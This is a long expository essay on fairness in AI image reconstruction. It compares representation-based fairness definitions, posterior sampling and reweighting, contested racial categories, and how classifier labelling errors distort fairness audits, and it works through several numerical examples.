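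But the principle does not settle the dispute about counting, because someone has to decide which declines are disproportionate. Moving from equal counts to equal rates lowers the minority's error rate by 15 percentage points and raises the majority's by less than 4. The change seems favorable when measured in rates, but the total number of errors stays the same, because errors affect 30 fewer people in the minority and 30 more in the majority.

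Lazar and Stone also think a gap is less unjust when it comes from an innocent statistical effect than when it comes from training on the results of past injustice. A reconstruction system can have both kinds of gap. Part of a minority's higher error rate may come from the group's small size, and part from a training set that underrepresents the group even relative to that size. The minority has a stronger complaint about the second part, and better data might reduce it without any sacrifice by the majority.

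Leben's *Normative Principles for Evaluating Fairness in Machine Learning* treats success and error rates as goods and burdens to distribute, and considers principles based on compensation, desert, consent, intentions and consequences. Compensation would favour a group that has suffered past exclusion. An appeal to consequences supports counting every error equally only if all errors do equal harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports the philosopher Robert Long's argument that fair treatment requires taking account of the different harms that errors do to different groups. Suppose that being shown as white harms a Black user twice as much as being shown as Black harms a white user, because it repeats a familiar form of exclusion. If the minority in the table is Black and the majority white, the equal-counts system does 50 + 2 × 50 = 150 units of harm and the equal-rates system does 80 + 2 ×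 20 = 120. Someone who simply adds up harms would then prefer equal rates. The factor of two is invented, and there is no agreed way to measure it, but any claim that errors in the two directions matter equally also depends on a judgement about their relative harm.

### The user and the audience

RDP measures users' risk of not being shown as members of their own group. PR measures how visible each group is across the outputs as a whole. SPE adds a check on errors between pairs of groups, so it can detect when members of one group are shown as another but not the reverse, even if errors involving a third group leave PR satisfied.

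A system can show a group in the right proportion while misrepresenting many of its members. Given 200 minority sources, the equal-counts system produces 200 minority faces, so an audience sees the right mixture. But 50 of those faces belong to majority users, and 50 minority users appear as members of the majority. The equal-rates system protects more minority users but makes the group look larger than it is. Of its 260 minority faces, 80 come from majority sources, so almost a third would mislead a viewer about the person in the photograph.

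Political theorists have long debated why an assembly should resemble the population. Chasalow and Levy trace one answer to Anne Phillips, whose "politics of presence" holds that people who share an identity or experience with a group are better advocates for it. *Diverse Representation via Computational Participatory Elections* (2022) draws on Jane Mansbridge for a related, instrumental argument that an elected body is more likely to deal with a group's concerns when more of the group's members sit in it. These arguments give little support to PR, because a reconstructed face does not vote or speak for anyone. Chasalow and Levy also mention the symbolic value of likeness, which can inspire trust, and this argument applies better to reconstruction. If a city restores its old portraits and half of the Black residents come out white, the exhibition misrepresents who lived there.

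PR would prevent that change in the overall mixture, but it would also reproduce any imbalance in the original collection. If photographers rarely took pictures of Black residents, a system that satisfies PR will keep such pictures rare. *Debias Anything* (2026) presents a method for making image generators follow chosen proportions. Its ethics statement similarly notes that the method can enforce a distribution but "says nothing about which distribution is fair".

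Laszkiewicz and colleagues recommend choosing between RDP and PR according to how the system will be used, though they think it is rarely wise to ignore either one completely. RDP is the natural test when people store small images and enlarge them later, because the aim is to recover what each picture showed. When a researcher uses small images as rough guidance for a synthetic dataset, the final mix of groups matters more than whether each source is preserved. Laszkiewicz and colleagues recommend PR for producing a dataset that represents every group equally, but PR has that effect only if the sources are already balanced. PR is of little use to a family restoring a photograph of a grandmother, because correct proportions across all the program's users don't help if the restored picture shows someone else.

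## Fairness given the same degraded input, and posterior sampling

What matters more to the family with the grandmother's photograph is how a program treats pictures that look the same as theirs after blurring. Jalal and colleagues wanted a definition that speaks to this concern without requiring equal accuracy for every user. Some images are harder to reconstruct than others, so equal accuracy would hold everyone down to the level of the hardest cases. Their solution, Conditional Proportional Representation (CPR), applies Proportional Representation (PR) separately to each set of users whose sources produce the same degraded input y:

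P(x̂ ∈ cᵢ | y) = P(x* ∈ cᵢ | y) for every i and every y.

Under CPR, if 30 per cent of the portraits that shrink to a given set of pixels show women, the program must return a portrait of a woman for those pixels 30 per cent of the time. Averaging this condition over all inputs gives PR, so CPR is stricter.

CPR generally requires a random output. A deterministic program would return a woman for those pixels either every time or never, so it can satisfy CPR only if each input reveals the group of its source.

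### Why the most accurate program returns only dogs

In a hypothetical set of 135 pictures, 108 show dogs and 27 show cats, so dogs make up 80 per cent. After blurring, two thirds of the cats and one third of the dogs look cat-like, and the rest look dog-like.

| Degraded input | From cats | From dogs | Probability that the source was a cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat-like | 18 | 36 | 1/3 |
| Dog-like | 9 | 72 | 1/9 |

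As in the earlier example with these proportions, even a cat-like input probably came from a dog. The most accurate program therefore returns a dog for every input and is right for 108 of the 135 pictures.

This program would output a cat only if a cat were more than four times as likely as a dog to produce the input. If cats made up 1 per cent of the sources, a cat would have to be more than 99 times as likely to produce it. Maximizing accuracy favours the majority because the larger the majority's share, the stronger the evidence needed to outweigh the prior.

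Jalal and colleagues trace PULSE's behaviour to a similar rule, maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation, which some of them had used in 2017. MAP returns the single most likely image given y, and they regard PULSE as an improved version of it. Because MAP compares individual images rather than whole species, it could in principle favour a minority whose pictures closely resemble one another, but in their experiments it favoured the majority.

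CPR instead requires the program to output a cat for one third of the cat-like inputs and one ninth of the dog-like ones. On average, 6 of the 18 cat-like cats and 1 of the 9 dog-like cats come out as cats, which is 7 of 27. The program keeps 24 + 64 = 88 of the 108 dogs as dogs, or 22/27. It turns 20 cats into dogs and 20 dogs into cats, so each kind of error affects 4/27 of all pictures. Accuracy falls from 80 per cent to 19/27, or about 70 per cent.

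This loss has a limit. If the likeliest group has probability m given some input, always choosing it produces an error with probability 1 − m. Choosing at random in proportion to the probabilities is right at least m² of the time, so it produces an error with probability at most

1 − m² = (1 − m)(1 + m) ≤ 2(1 − m).

Meeting CPR therefore never requires more than twice as many errors as the most accurate program makes.

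A program that only has to satisfy PR can get more pictures right. Suppose it returns a cat for half of the cat-like inputs and for none of the dog-like ones. It produces 27 cats, which is the correct number. It gets 99 pictures right, compared with 95 for the CPR program, and preserves 9 cats instead of 7. It still violates CPR, because the nine cats with dog-like inputs have no chance of coming out as cats. Jalal and colleagues consider CPR fair because every image that could have led to the input "gets a chance at being represented". In this example, giving every cat that chance lowers the preservation rate for cats as a group. A cat owner who doesn't yet know how the picture will blur would have a better chance of getting a cat back from the PR program.

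### Posterior sampling by a noisy climb

The posterior is the distribution of sources given the degraded input. By Bayes' rule it is

p(x | y) = p(y | x) p(x) / p(y),

where p(x) is the prior and p(y | x) is the probability that image x would produce y. Posterior sampling draws a whole image at random from this distribution. If the images appear with the right probabilities, so do the groups they belong to, and CPR holds. Jalal and colleagues prove that no other method satisfies CPR for every possible grouping. For one fixed grouping there are cruder methods, such as drawing the species by lottery and then returning the same stock picture of a cat each time.

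Nobody can list all possible faces with their probabilities, so in practice programs only approximate a draw. Jalal and colleagues use Langevin dynamics, which starts from random noise and repeatedly updates the image:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + γₜ ∇ log p(xₜ | y) + √(2γₜ) ξₜ.

Here xₜ is the image after t updates, as a list of pixel values, and γₜ is the step size. The gradient ∇ log p(xₜ | y) points in the direction of the pixel changes that raise the posterior probability fastest, and ξₜ is random noise drawn anew from a standard normal distribution at each update.

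The gradient has two parts, because p(y) does not depend on x:

∇ log p(x | y) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(y | x).

The first part, the score of the prior, pushes the image towards realistic faces. A neural network trained on photographs estimates it. The second part pushes the image x towards agreement with the input y. If a matrix A describes the blurring and the input contains random noise of size σ, this part is −Aᵀ(Ax − y)/σ². Each update computes both parts, moves the pixels a small distance in the combined direction and adds noise. For faces, Jalal and colleagues made 6,933 updates, lowering σ from 348 to 0.01 so that agreement with the input had little influence at first and a great deal by the end. They kept the first image that each run produced instead of picking the best of several.

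Without the added noise, the image would move to a nearby peak of probability and stay there, much as PULSE's search settles on one face that fits. The noise can move it off a peak. With many small steps, the share of runs that end in a region approaches that region's total posterior probability, so more runs may end near a broad, low peak than near a tall, narrow one.

That guarantee holds only in the limit of infinitely many, infinitely small steps, and faster methods add further errors. Diffusion samplers, now a common choice, turn noise into an image in stages. Each stage requires the probability of y given a half-finished image, which is an average over all the clean images it could still become. Popular methods approximate this average using a single best guess or a bell curve. Burns and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?*, found that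 these approximations can give clusters of plausible images the wrong relative weights and can produce images that do not fit the input at all. These failures occurred even with simple linear blurring.

A sampler with the wrong weights violates CPR, even if each picture looks sharp and plausible. For example, it could return a cat for one in ten cat-like inputs when it should do so for one in three. *Unbiased Diffusion Variational Inversion via Principled Posterior Matching* (2026) compares repeated draws for faces with a masked region and reports that established methods produce nearly identical outputs. *PosteriorBench* (2026) finds persistent gaps between sampled and true posteriors in physics problems. A system described as a posterior sampler may therefore satisfy CPR only roughly.

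Posterior sampling can also be justified without mentioning groups. *Reasons for the Superiority of Stochastic Estimators over Deterministic Ones* (2022) proves that when a degradation adds no randomness, as with plain shrinking, only posterior sampling produces outputs that all degrade back to their inputs and that together have the same distribution as the sources. PULSE aims for the first property and for realism in each face, but a set of realistic faces can still be far too white.

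### Why the errors balance

The 20 errors in each direction are no accident, because CPR implies Symmetric Pairwise Error (SPE), the condition of equal error counts between any two groups. The proof depends on the program knowing nothing about the source except y. Ohayon and colleagues make the same assumption and point out that it fits most restoration programs. Once y is fixed, x̂ and x* are therefore independent, and their probabilities multiply:

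P(x̂ ∈ cᵢ, x* ∈ cⱼ) = E[P(x̂ ∈ cᵢ | y) P(x* ∈ cⱼ | y)],

where E is the average over inputs. CPR allows x* to replace x̂ in the first factor:

P(x̂ ∈ cᵢ, x* ∈ cⱼ) = E[P(x* ∈ cᵢ | y) P(x* ∈ cⱼ | y)].

Exchanging i and j leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so the left-hand side must also be symmetric in i and j, which is what SPE requires. In the example, the 54 cat-like inputs contribute 54 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 12 errors in each direction, and the 81 dog-like inputs contribute 81 × 1/9 × 8/9 = 8.

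### A score that CPR minimizes

Posterior sampling loses to the all-dog program on accuracy, but Jalal and colleagues define another score on which it wins. Representation cross-entropy (RCE) applies to groups that do not overlap and together cover all images. It is

RCE = −E[log P(x̂ ∈ U(x*) | y)],

where U(x*) is the group of the source and the average covers all sources and their inputs. For each picture, the score looks at how likely the program was to return the right group. The penalty is zero if the right group was certain and grows without limit as its probability approaches zero.

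Suppose the program returns a cat for a cat-like input with probability q. One third of these inputs come from cats, so the average penalty is

−(1/3) log q − (2/3) log(1 − q).

Setting the derivative to zero gives (1/3)/q = (2/3)/(1 − q), so the best choice is q = 1/3, the probability that CPR requires. The general proof splits the score in two:

RCE = H(U | y) + E[KL(P ‖ Q)].

P is the true probabilities of the groups given y, and Q is the program's. The entropy H(U | y) measures how uncertain the source's group remains once y is known, and no program can change it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P ‖ Q) measures how far Q is from P. It is never negative and is zero only when P and Q agree, so a program minimizes RCE exactly when it satisfies CPR. With natural logarithms, posterior sampling has an RCE of 0.46 in the example, and the all-dog program has an infinite RCE.

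This is not an independent argument for CPR, because it depends on using the logarithm, which makes the penalty infinite when anyone has no chance of a correct result. Counting every error equally would again favor returning only dogs. RCE is more useful for ranking programs that don't satisfy CPR.

### Reweighting the groups

Posterior sampling preserves 26 per cent of the cats and 81 per cent of the dogs, which badly violates Representation Demographic Parity (RDP), the requirement of equal preservation rates. Jalal and colleagues propose to repair this by changing how common each group is in the prior:

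p_λ(x) = Σᵢ λᵢ p(x | x ∈ cᵢ), with weights λᵢ that add up to 1.

The pictures within each group keep their relative probabilities. The theorem states that for any division into separate groups, some choice of weights makes posterior sampling satisfy RDP.

With two groups, each weight is one half, so the probability of a cat becomes 2/3 for a cat-like input and 1/3 for a dog-like one. The program preserves 12 + 3 = 15 of the 27 cats and 12 + 48 = 60 of the 108 dogs, which is 5/9 of each. The rates are equal because posterior sampling satisfies PR in an imaginary population of half cats and half dogs, where PR guarantees RDP. These rates carry over to the real pictures, since a group's preservation rate depends only on what happens to its own members, but the proportions do not. The program turns 48 dogs into cats, so cats make up 63 of the 135 outputs, or 47 per cent.

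With more groups, equal weights may not equalize the preservation rates, because blurring makes some groups harder to tell apart than others. The proof starts from the weights that minimize the gap between the highest and lowest preservation rates. If a gap remained, slightly increasing the weights of the groups with the lowest rates would raise their rates and lower the others, narrowing the gap and contradicting the choice of weights.

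But changing the weights cannot always lower the highest rate. In the earlier case of recognisable dogs and easily confused cats and rabbits, posterior sampling preserves every dog and gets some cats and rabbits wrong, whatever the weights. No weights achieve RDP there, so the theorem needs an extra condition that the groups are sufficiently hard to tell apart from the inputs.

Reweighted sampling can also reach RDP with more errors than necessary. In the example, a program that simply returns the species the input resembles preserves two thirds of each group.

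| Program | Cats preserved | Dogs preserved | Cats among outputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest species | 0 of 27 | 108 of 108 | 0% | 80% |
| Cat for half of the cat-like inputs | 9 of 27 | 90 of 108 | 20% | 73% |
| Posterior sampling | 7 of 27 | 88 of 108 | 20% | 70% |
| Species the input resembles | 18 of 27 | 72 of 108 | 40% | 67% |
| Posterior sampling, reweighted to 50/50 | 15 of 27 | 60 of 108 | 47% | 56% |

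The program that decides by resemblance satisfies RDP, does better than reweighted sampling for both species, and distorts the proportions less. But unlike sampling, it gives cats with dog-like inputs no chance of being reconstructed as cats. Anyone who wants RDP and doesn't value that chance for its own sake has no reason to sample here.

### Likenesses, suspects and pronouns

A user who wants a likeness may find it strange to call a random draw fair. If two people's portraits are identical after downscaling, the program can by chance give them faces of different races. Jalal and colleagues answer that a dissatisfied user can run the program again or look at several results together.

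Running it again costs some users more than others. If every input could have come from any of the groups, a member of group i needs on average

Σ P(y | cᵢ) / P(cᵢ | y) = Σ P(y) / P(cᵢ) = 1 / P(cᵢ)

draws to see a member of that group, where the sums cover all inputs. That is 5 draws for a cat and 1.25 for a dog. Surprisingly, clearer inputs don't change the average unless they rule a group out altogether, because the few misleading inputs that remain then need a great many draws.

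A handful of draws may also miss the right answer. In *From Posterior Sampling to Meaningful Diversity in Image Restoration*, Cohen, Bahat and colleagues (2023) masked the eyes in a portrait and had a program fill them in ten times. None of the ten faces wore glasses, though glasses appeared rarely among 100 draws. They also tried choosing five results from a large set by starting with one at random and repeatedly adding the one least like those already chosen. Participants in their online studies found such sets more diverse than five random draws. A deliberately varied set breaks the proportions that CPR requires, but this does little harm to a user who knows what the person looked like and only has to recognise the right picture.

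Police who enlarge a blurred image of a suspect don't have that knowledge. In January 2026, after a masked immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis, people on X asked the chatbot Grok to "unmask" the agent. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert, told NPR (2026) that AI enhancement "has a tendency to hallucinate facial details". An invented face of the agent led people to target the wrong person, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *AI image of Alex Pretti's killing is the latest altered photo*. In September, a sheriff in Martin County, North Carolina, took down an AI-altered picture that his office had posted after a break-in at a speedway, and ended the practice (Weston, 2026, *Martin County Sheriff's Office will no longer use artificial intelligence*).

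Such pictures would still be unsafe under CPR. The invented suspects would have the right racial mix over many cases, but each face could still resemble an innocent stranger. CPR compares only the person in the source with the person in the output, so it ignores the harm to the stranger. The all-dog rule would at least concentrate these false leads on the majority, so a minority might reasonably prefer it to CPR here. Showing an investigator many draws together could be useful, because it would make it obvious how little the pixels reveal.

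The problem is easier to avoid in translation. On its own, the Turkish question "Biliyor mu?" can mean "Does she know?" or "Does he know?" *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2020) reports that Google Translate used to give only one translation, in which the doctor was a man and the nurse was a woman. This applies the rule of the most likely group to pronouns. If 90 per cent of the nurses in such sentences were women, a translator that satisfied CPR would choose at random, writing "she" 90 per cent of the time and "he" 10 per cent. Readers would find that baffling, especially if the pronoun for the same nurse changed halfway through a letter.

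Since December 2018 Google has shown both translations for some sentences. Google Research's *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate* estimates that about 10 per cent of Turkish queries are ambiguous in this way. The two versions are listed alphabetically by label, according to Google's *Get gendered translations*, so "feminine" comes before "masculine" in English. This order requires no estimate of how many nurses are women. But the method works only when there are few possible answers. Google offers it for single words in several languages and for short phrases and sentences in fewer. A long text with ten ambiguous people would have 1,024 versions. A blurred face has far more possible reconstructions, so a program has to select a few using a prior or some other rule.

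### Whose distribution should the prior describe?

CPR compares the outputs with P(x* ∈ cᵢ | y), which depends on how common each group is among the sources. The example assumed that 20 per cent of the sources were cats. Suppose that a program does exact posterior sampling but learned its prior from a collection with only 5 per cent cats. Given the same 135 pictures, it preserves about 7 per cent of the cats, compared with 26 per cent under the correct prior, and cats make up about 5 per cent of its outputs. The program therefore satisfies CPR relative to its training data but not relative to the pictures people submit.

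Jalal and colleagues avoid the problem in theory by defining x* as a draw from the "distribution of users", and in their tests on cats and dogs by matching the mix of test pictures to the training data. This is a sensible way to test the sampler, but if a company trains on photographs from Flickr and sells its program worldwide, the mix of pictures from its users will not match the training data.

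The training data is the least justified choice of standard. Its proportions may only reflect who posted photographs on a certain website, and a developer could make almost any output "proportional" by choosing the dataset. Checking a program against its own training prior can show whether the sampler works, but not whether its results are fair.

The distribution of users fits the purpose of reconstruction much better, because it determines how often an answer is right. But it is hard to know and may change. If cat owners leave because the program works badly for them, and cats fall from 20 to 10 per cent of the sources, posterior sampling with an updated prior preserves only 14 per cent of cats, which gives the remaining cat owners more reason to leave. It is also unclear which users to count. A photograph uploaded in Dakar could be grouped with all uploads worldwide or only with those from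 Senegal, and the two choices may lead to different faces.

For enlarged pictures of suspects, the group that corresponds to the users is the people whom cameras record committing crimes. Nobody knows the makeup of this group, and arrest records reflect where the police look as well as who offends. A sampler with a prior based on those records could satisfy CPR relative to them and still reproduce the bias of past policing in the faces it generates.

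Anyone can look up the makeup of the wider population in a census. It is a reasonable substitute when developers know nothing about their users, and using it prevents them from picking a convenient dataset. But it gives wrong answers for collections whose makeup differs from the population's. A program restoring portraits from a historically Black college should not make most of the students white just because most Americans are.

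Laszkiewicz and colleagues depart from all three when an input contains no information about race. In that case they want the program to return every racial category equally often, a condition they call uninformative conditional proportional representation (UCPR). Given a picture of a cat or dog reduced to one grey pixel, a program satisfying CPR would return a cat 20 per cent of the time, and one satisfying UCPR would do so 50 per cent of the time. Laszkiewicz and colleagues think a program should not favour any race without evidence. A defender of CPR would reply that the make-up of the users is evidence, and that ignoring it means reconstructing more people as the wrong race.

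For reconstruction, the reply seems right about accuracy, and the users' distribution is the best default. Developers may have good reasons to depart from it, such as protecting a group that already suffers from exclusion, but they should defend the change as a choice about whom to favour, not as a better guess about the source. Outsiders will find either choice hard to check. Jalal and colleagues admit that verifying CPR requires full knowledge of both the sources and the degradation, whereas counting faces is enough to test PR.

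Equal shares also depend on the choice of groups. If a developer splits cats into two breeds but keeps dogs as one category, UCPR raises the cats' combined share of the outputs from half to two thirds, even though the grey pixel is the same.

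## Groups with no agreed boundaries

The fairness definitions for reconstruction all require a finished list of groups, which someone has to choose. Splitting cats by breed while counting all dogs together is arbitrary, but it doesn't affect anyone's social standing. Similar choices about people are contested. For example, South Asians and East Asians can be counted as one group or two, and their facial features don't determine which is right.

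### Who counts as what

Sociologists generally regard race as a social construction, meaning that laws, institutions and conflicts produced the categories and could have produced different ones. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2019) criticises fairness researchers for treating race as a fixed trait of each person. Official racial categories in the United States have changed repeatedly. In the late nineteenth century, the census used terms such as "quadroon" and "octoroon" for fractions of Black ancestry. Interviewers decided each person's race until 1960, when people began to answer for themselves. A 1977 directive gave federal agencies five standard groups, one of which combined Asians with Pacific Islanders. A 1997 revision separated those two, reclassified Hispanics as an ethnic group and let people report more than one race.

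Even at a single moment, "race" can mean several things. The sociologist Wendy Roth, whose work Hanna and colleagues rely on, distinguishes the identity people would state in their own words, the box they tick on a form, the race that others see in them (observed race), the race they believe others see, and physical features such as skin colour. These can differ for the same person. Self-identified race is more useful for studying how people vote, and observed race for studying discrimination. When Junia Howell and Michael Emerson compared five measures of race as predictors of inequality in the United States, each gave a different result.

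Suppose a woman identifies as Latina but strangers usually take her for white. If a program sharpens her photograph into a face that strangers also take for white, it has preserved her observed race, whether or not she feels the picture represents her. Observed race is the fairer test of a program that receives only pixels, because the program can hardly do more than preserve it, but it is not always what the user cares about.

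Combinations of groups cause a different problem. Jalal and colleagues note that one may care about all women and all people of colour, and also about women of colour in particular. In this invented example, a program reconstructs 100 people from each of four groups.

| Source | Sex and race both preserved | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| White women | 100 | none |
| Men of colour | 100 | none |
| White men | 80 | 20 shown as women of colour |
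| Women of colour | 60 | 20 shown as white women, 20 as men of colour |

The program preserves the sex of 90 per cent of women and 90 per cent of men, and the race of 90 per cent of white people and 90 per cent of people of colour. It therefore satisfies Representation Demographic Parity (RDP), which requires equal preservation rates, for both sex and race, but it misrepresents two in five women of colour.

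The people who compile a dataset often decide how its groups are defined. *FairFace* (Kärkkäinen and Joo, 2019) describes a collection of 108,501 photographs that researchers now widely use to test for racial bias. Kärkkäinen and Joo started from the census categories, counted Latino as a race and divided Asians into several groups. They dropped Native Americans and Pacific Islanders because they had found very few examples. Anyone who relies on the resulting seven labels cannot tell when a program turns Native Americans into members of other groups. Sometimes nobody knows how the groups were defined. The journalist who described the methods behind the best-known analysis of COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, told Hanna and colleagues that he did not know how the county had classified defendants by race.

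Some researchers use skin tone instead, which avoids naming races. But lighting changes how skin tone appears, and Kärkkäinen and Joo found that skin tone could not separate East Asian from white faces. Laszkiewicz and colleagues tried automatic estimates of skin tone on the same photographs and judged them unreliable.

Giving up racial categories would be worse. People suffer discrimination because of race, even though race may be a construction, and detecting a harm that falls mainly on Black people requires some record of who is Black. Hanna and colleagues accept this, and even reject a proposal to replace race with "race-like" categories that an algorithm would infer from patterns such as segregation, because people would still interpret these as race. They ask researchers to explain which categories they used and who assigned them, and to collect several measures of race where possible.

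### Splitting one group into two

Jalal and colleagues respond to these disputes by looking for programs that don't need a list of groups. A program satisfies a definition obliviously if it meets the definition for every possible collection of groups without using any such collection when it reconstructs an image.

RDP fails this test even for groupings that people commonly use. Let A be Asian people, made up of South Asians (A₁) and East Asians (A₂), and let B be white people. Suppose a program produces these results.

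| Source | Shown as A₁ | Shown as A₂ | Shown as B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| A₂ | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| B | 15% | 15% | 70% |

With three groups, every preservation rate is 70 per cent and RDP holds. If A₁ and A₂ are combined into a single group A, showing a South Asian person as East Asian no longer counts as an error. The preservation rate for A rises to 90 per cent while the rate for B stays at 70 per cent, so the same pictures violate RDP.

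The general proof follows the same steps. Let r be the common preservation rate under the three-group version, q₁₂ the share of A₁ shown as A₂, q₂₁ the share of A₂ shown as A₁, and α the fraction of A that belongs to A₁. The preservation rate for A as a whole is

α(r + q₁₂) + (1 − α)(r + q₂₁) = r + αq₁₂ + (1 − α)q₂₁.

The two-group version requires this rate to equal the rate for B, which is r. Since α is strictly between 0 and 1, both q₁₂ and q₂₁ must be zero. A program can therefore satisfy RDP for both groupings only if it never confuses South Asians with East Asians, which is impossible when some blurred inputs could have come from either.

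A defender of RDP could object that this compares parts of one group with the whole of another. If B also consists of two subgroups that the program swaps 20 per cent of the time, all four subgroups have a rate of 70 per cent and both large groups have a rate of 90 per cent, so RDP holds at each level. This is a fair reply to the example, but it works only if someone can find a division of white people that matches the division of Asians, and if the program confuses both pairs of subgroups equally often.

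The reply also fails against the full theorem that only perfect reconstruction satisfies RDP obliviously. Suppose a program sometimes returns picture x₁ when the source was a different picture, x. A critic can put x in A₁, x₁ in A₂, and some of the remaining pictures in B. The program then confuses A₁ with A₂, so it must violate RDP for at least one of the two groupings.

### Fairness for every possible grouping

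Conditional Proportional Representation (CPR) avoids this conflict. It requires the outputs for a given degraded input to fall into each group as often as the sources of that input do, and the probabilities of the subgroups add up to the probability of the whole group. If 30 per cent of the sources behind an input are South Asian and 20 per cent are East Asian, then 50 per cent are Asian. A program that returns the two subgroups at the right rates therefore returns the whole group at the right rate.

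Posterior sampling, which draws the output at random from all possible sources in proportion to their probability, satisfies CPR for every grouping. The proof that nothing else does is short. For a set of pictures U, let P(U | y) be the probability that the source belongs to U given the input y, and let Q(U | y) be the probability that the program's output does. Any set can serve as a group, so oblivious CPR requires

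Q(U | y) = P(U | y) for every U.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one set:

TV(Q, P) = sup |Q(U | y) − P(U | y)|, taken over all sets U.

Here every gap is zero, so the distance is zero and the two distributions are identical. The program must therefore draw from the posterior, except perhaps on inputs that occur with probability zero. If there are finitely many possible pictures, the argument is simpler, because each picture can be its own group and CPR then fixes the probability of every picture.

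Most of these groups, such as portraits with a reddish pixel in the top left corner, have no social meaning or history of discrimination. Jalal and colleagues concede that full obliviousness may be too strong a requirement. This does little to defend RDP, since their first theorem needs only two groupings that people really use. It is a stronger objection to the claim that posterior sampling is uniquely fair, because a developer who cares about a few particular groups can satisfy CPR in other ways.

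Methods other than posterior sampling can erase groups that the developer forgot. If a tenth of the cats that fit an input have long hair, a program that picks the species at random and then returns a stock picture may never return a long-haired cat. When posterior sampling returns a cat, it has long hair a tenth of the time, even if nobody has thought about hair. Jalal and colleagues see this as a particular benefit for groups that lack the power to make designers consider them. The benefit still depends on the prior, because a sampler trained on very few photographs of Native Americans will rarely return one.

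Obliviousness also answers only part of the criticism that inspired it. Hanna and colleagues object both to unstable categories and to the way group fairness treats all groups as interchangeable, ignoring the hierarchy among them. An oblivious program does this more thoroughly than any other, since it gives Black people the same protection as people with a reddish pixel in their portraits. Giving an oppressed group more weight requires telling the program who belongs to it, as Jalal and colleagues acknowledge.

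A developer can still leave groups out of the program and use them to check its results. Real samplers only approximate the posterior, so someone has to check whether they fail for particular groups, preferably under several groupings. This check requires a label for every face.

### Labels for faces that belong to nobody

A generated face has no ancestry or self-identified race. Of Roth's meanings of race, only observed race and physical features apply to it, so a viewer, or a classifier trained on viewers' judgments, has to assign the label. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, a 2026 survey, describes automated audits that label generated images with ready-made tools such as CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text.

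The FairFace labels come from strangers' impressions. Three crowd workers judged each photograph, and a label counted as true if at least two agreed. If all three disagreed, Kärkkäinen and Joo asked three more workers. They discarded the photograph if the second group also disagreed, which removed some of the faces that are hardest to categorise.

People who label different face collections also place the boundaries between groups differently. In *One Label, One Billion Faces*, Khan and Fu (2021) trained one classifier on each of four collections that use equivalent categories for Black, white, Asian and South Asian faces. They ran all four classifiers on photographs of people from eight ethnic groups and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was 0.96 for Koreans but 0.47 for Filipinos, and 0.94 for Icelanders but 0.49 for Sardinians.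 Each group had only 27 to 49 faces, but the gaps are large. Khan and Fu conclude that the categories partly encode stereotypes and work best for people who fit those stereotypes.

The race classifier released with FairFace is right about 71 per cent of the time on FairFace photographs, according to Laszkiewicz and colleagues, who used it to test reconstruction programs. Its measured accuracy is much higher in other tests.

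- Khan and Fu trained their own classifier on FairFace with four categories instead of seven, and it was right for 86 per cent of held-out photographs. Merging categories raises accuracy for the same reason that merging A₁ and A₂ raised the preservation rate.
- *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) reports 92.8 per cent for the FairFace classifier on a specially chosen set of images.
- *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports 95 to 96 per cent for FairFace and CLIP on 1,832 generated faces.

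The last test took the true label from the prompt, such as "a group of three Black women". A generator given such a prompt may draw people who look typical of the category and are therefore easy to label. Reconstructing a blurred photograph of an actual person may produce a more ambiguous face, so the highest figures probably overstate how accurately the classifier labels reconstructions.

### How labelling errors create a gap

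Suppose that a program preserves 80 per cent of group a and 80 per cent of group b. A classifier correctly labels 95 per cent of the faces in group a but only 80 per cent of those in group b, and gives the rest the other group's label. The measured preservation rates are

group a: 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.80,

group b: 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.65.

In each line, the first term counts preserved faces that the classifier labels correctly, and the second counts failures that it mistakes for successes. The two kinds of labelling error happen to cancel in group a but not in group b, so an auditor would report a gap of 15 percentage points in a program that treats both groups equally.

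The same classifier can also hide a real gap. If the true rates were 70 per cent in group a and 90 per cent in group b, the measured rate would be 72.5 per cent in both.

Better classifiers reduce the problem, but 71 per cent accuracy still means that more than a quarter of labels are wrong. *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees* (2024) tests a related question for ordinary classifiers, using predicted group labels to estimate how much accuracy they lose when made fairer. When the label predictor was less than 90 per cent accurate, the resulting confidence intervals often missed the true values. Newer models are not always better at labelling. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (Atabuzzaman and Thomas, 2026) tested six models that answer questions about pictures and found accuracy close to zero on some racial groups in FairFace.

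Laszkiewicz and colleagues tried to reduce the effect of classifier errors by testing only on photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, 200 for each race. This removes labelling errors for the source photographs but not for the reconstructions. It also selects for people whose faces fit the classifier's categories, so the results are less informative about everyone else.

### Correcting the count

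If an auditor knows how often the classifier is wrong, simple algebra can undo the errors. Let m be the measured preservation rate for a group, α the classifier's accuracy on that group and β its accuracy on the other. The true rate p satisfies

m = pα + (1 − p)(1 − β), so p = (m − (1 − β)) / (α + β − 1).

For group a this gives (0.80 − 0.20)/0.75, and for group b (0.65 − 0.05)/0.75. Both equal 0.8.

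Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, developed this correction to estimate the mix of faces that a generator produces, and added a confidence interval. They call the method CLEAM (Classifier Error-Aware Measurement). To test it, they paid people to label thousands of generated faces. Women made up 64.2 per cent of the faces from StyleGAN2, a later version of the generator behind PULSE. A classifier with 97 per cent average accuracy put the share at about 61 per cent, and the correction raised the estimate to 63.8 per cent. This cut the error, as a fraction of the true share, from 4.98 to 0.62 per cent. A classifier with 86 per cent accuracy made the generator look almost balanced, at 53.2 per cent women, but the corrected estimate was 63.6 per cent. Teo and colleagues point out that some fairness improvements that earlier researchers reported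 were smaller than these errors.

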